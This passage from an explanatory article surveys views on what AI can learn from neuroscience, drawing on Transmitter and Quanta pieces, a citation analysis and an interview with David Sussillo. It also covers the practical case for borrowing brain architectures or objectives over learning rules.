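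In a 2024 podcast from the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Anthony Zador suggested looking at evolution and development for ways to learn from less data, and at how animals balance many objectives at once. He also favoured using spikes to save energy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) points to the brain's variety of cell types and its complex wiring as possible sources of ideas.

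The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* is more sceptical, arguing that digital computers can easily use mathematical operations that biological networks cannot, and that AI will keep advancing with computer hardware while neuroscience moves slowly. On this view, copying the brain could mean giving up some of a computer's advantages.

The Transmitter returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis. It found that the connection between the two fields is real and growing, though citations cannot show whether the borrowed ideas improved any system. A day later, the magazine published *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta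 Reality Labs. The interview presents the two fields as having diverged. According to its summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while in the long term "neuroscience may still unveil secrets for AI".

Borrowing architecture or objectives has a practical advantage over borrowing a learning rule, because engineers can test the idea with backpropagation on ordinary computers. If it fails, they know the learning rule was not the cause. The results can be unfavorable, as Su and Kempe's were for the model of the primary visual cortex.
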